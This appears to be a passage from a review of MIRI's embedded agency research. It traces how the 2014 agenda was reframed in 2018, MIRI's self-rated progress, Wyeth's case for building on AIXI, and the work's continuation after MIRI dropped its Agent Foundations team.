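
### Discovery, framing or priority

Soares wrote in 2018 that embedded agency had been one of MIRI's main priorities since 2014. He was applying a newer name to older work, but the 2014 agenda supports him, since it already describes an agent "embedded within and computed by a complex universe". MIRI's work on embeddedness therefore predates the changes of 2016 to 2018, when it started and largely abandoned one agenda, reorganised another and adopted a new name for it.

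MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows how the old headings correspond to the new ones. It also gives MIRI's own ratings of its progress, from 1 for limited to 5 for sizable:

| Heading in the 2014 agenda | Heading in 2018 | Progress in 2015, 2016 and 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Embedded world-models | 5, 5, 2 (rated with logical uncertainty) |
| Logical uncertainty | Embedded world-models | 5, 5, 2 (rated with world-models) |
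| Decision theory | Decision theory | 3, 3, 3 |
| Vingean reflection | Robust delegation | 3, 4, 4 |
| Error tolerance | Robust delegation | 1, 1, 2 |
| Value specification | Robust delegation | 1, 2, 1 |
| None | Subsystem alignment | Not rated |

The ratings reflect each year's most important results, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. MIRI warned that the new headings make its forecasts look better than they were. For 2016, it had predicted a 1 for Vingean reflection and 3s for error tolerance and value specification. The actual ratings were 4, 1 and 2. Combined under the single heading of robust delegation, these become a prediction of 3 and a result of 4.

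Little in the new scheme was newly discovered. Subsystem alignment was the only new heading for a particular problem, and even there Demski and Garrabrant credit Yudkowsky with pointing out the danger of mesa-optimizers in 2015. The change came in 2017, when several researchers began working on such problems.

MIRI announced plans to move effort away from embeddedness, first to machine learning and then to the private research, although Taylor's account suggests that the first shift was smaller in practice than planned.

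The main change was in framing. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein treated good goals and openness to correction as requirements for a safe AI that were separate from the question of how an agent should reason within its world. Demski and Garrabrant treated all of these as part of one subject. They argue that an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment, so building a trustworthy successor is not fundamentally different from keeping its own goals the same over time. This argument is convincing for an agent that gradually improves itself, but less so for people building an AI, because a machine may differ from its makers far more than they will differ from their future selves.

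Yudkowsky told the Open Philanthropy Project in 2016 that progress in AI safety mainly looks like "progress in conceptual clarity", and Soares wrote two years later that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle". By that standard, the change of framing in "Embedded Agency" was a research result. But outsiders will find the standard hard to apply, because a misleading way of dividing up a subject is harder to detect than a flaw in a theorem and may only become apparent after years of slow progress.

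### Build on AIXI or start again?

Wyeth disagrees with the direction much of this research took. He thinks the philosophical problems with AIXI are overstated and that theories of embedded agency should build on it. He suspects that the online community around MIRI has a contrarian streak, which leads its members to reject a whole approach as soon as they find a philosophical limitation and invent something new, such as logical induction or infra-Bayesianism.

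He doubts that embedded agency has a single correct theory, because the requirements may be too vague to have a unique answer. He would rather study variations on AIXI, such as Self-AIXI and his own version that recomputes its past actions. Apart from the limits on computing power, he expects fairly small changes to AIXI to be enough in practice if engineers guide the agent early on. He also thinks that any rigorous theory of AI safety will probably need an embedded version of AIXI to ensure that the agent's goals refer to the right things in its world. He admits that he knows the rival theories only in passing, and that his case for the relevance of his own work sounds about as good as the cases for those theories.

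The two sides are closer than this suggests. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as both an inspiration and a foil, and say they want to understand Emmy as well as they already understand Alexei. Soares told the reviewers in 2016 that MIRI was "starting with things like Solomonoff induction and working inwards". MIRI's researchers also helped create reflective AIXI.

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem would remain after repairs to AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant think an embedded agent faces several problems that differ in kind from the one AIXI solves, so a better approximation of AIXI would not solve them. The results so far partly support both sides. Variations on AIXI can now learn about interference with their hardware and predict agents as powerful as themselves, which many people had thought would need a different approach. But these agents still have unlimited computing power,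 and nobody has found a small change to AIXI that lets it reason well while being smaller than its world.

### After 2018

MIRI as a whole moved away from agent foundations, although Garrabrant, Demski and others there continued to work on it. MIRI's leaders came to think that none of the research under way was promising enough to be the organisation's main focus, but they kept funding researchers to follow their own ideas.

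That arrangement ended in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), Demski reported that MIRI had eliminated its Agent Foundations team as part of a change of strategy. He had been out of a job for just over a month and was returning to research although he had not yet found funding.

Others have continued the work. In 2025, Wyeth and Hutter published their analysis of joint AIXI, Meulemans and colleagues published their theory of agents that predict one another, and Lewandowski and colleagues published their study of agents with limited capacity. All three papers have "embedded" or "embeddedness" in their titles. Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine-learning agenda, co-wrote the 2025 paper that completed the solution to the grain of truth problem.
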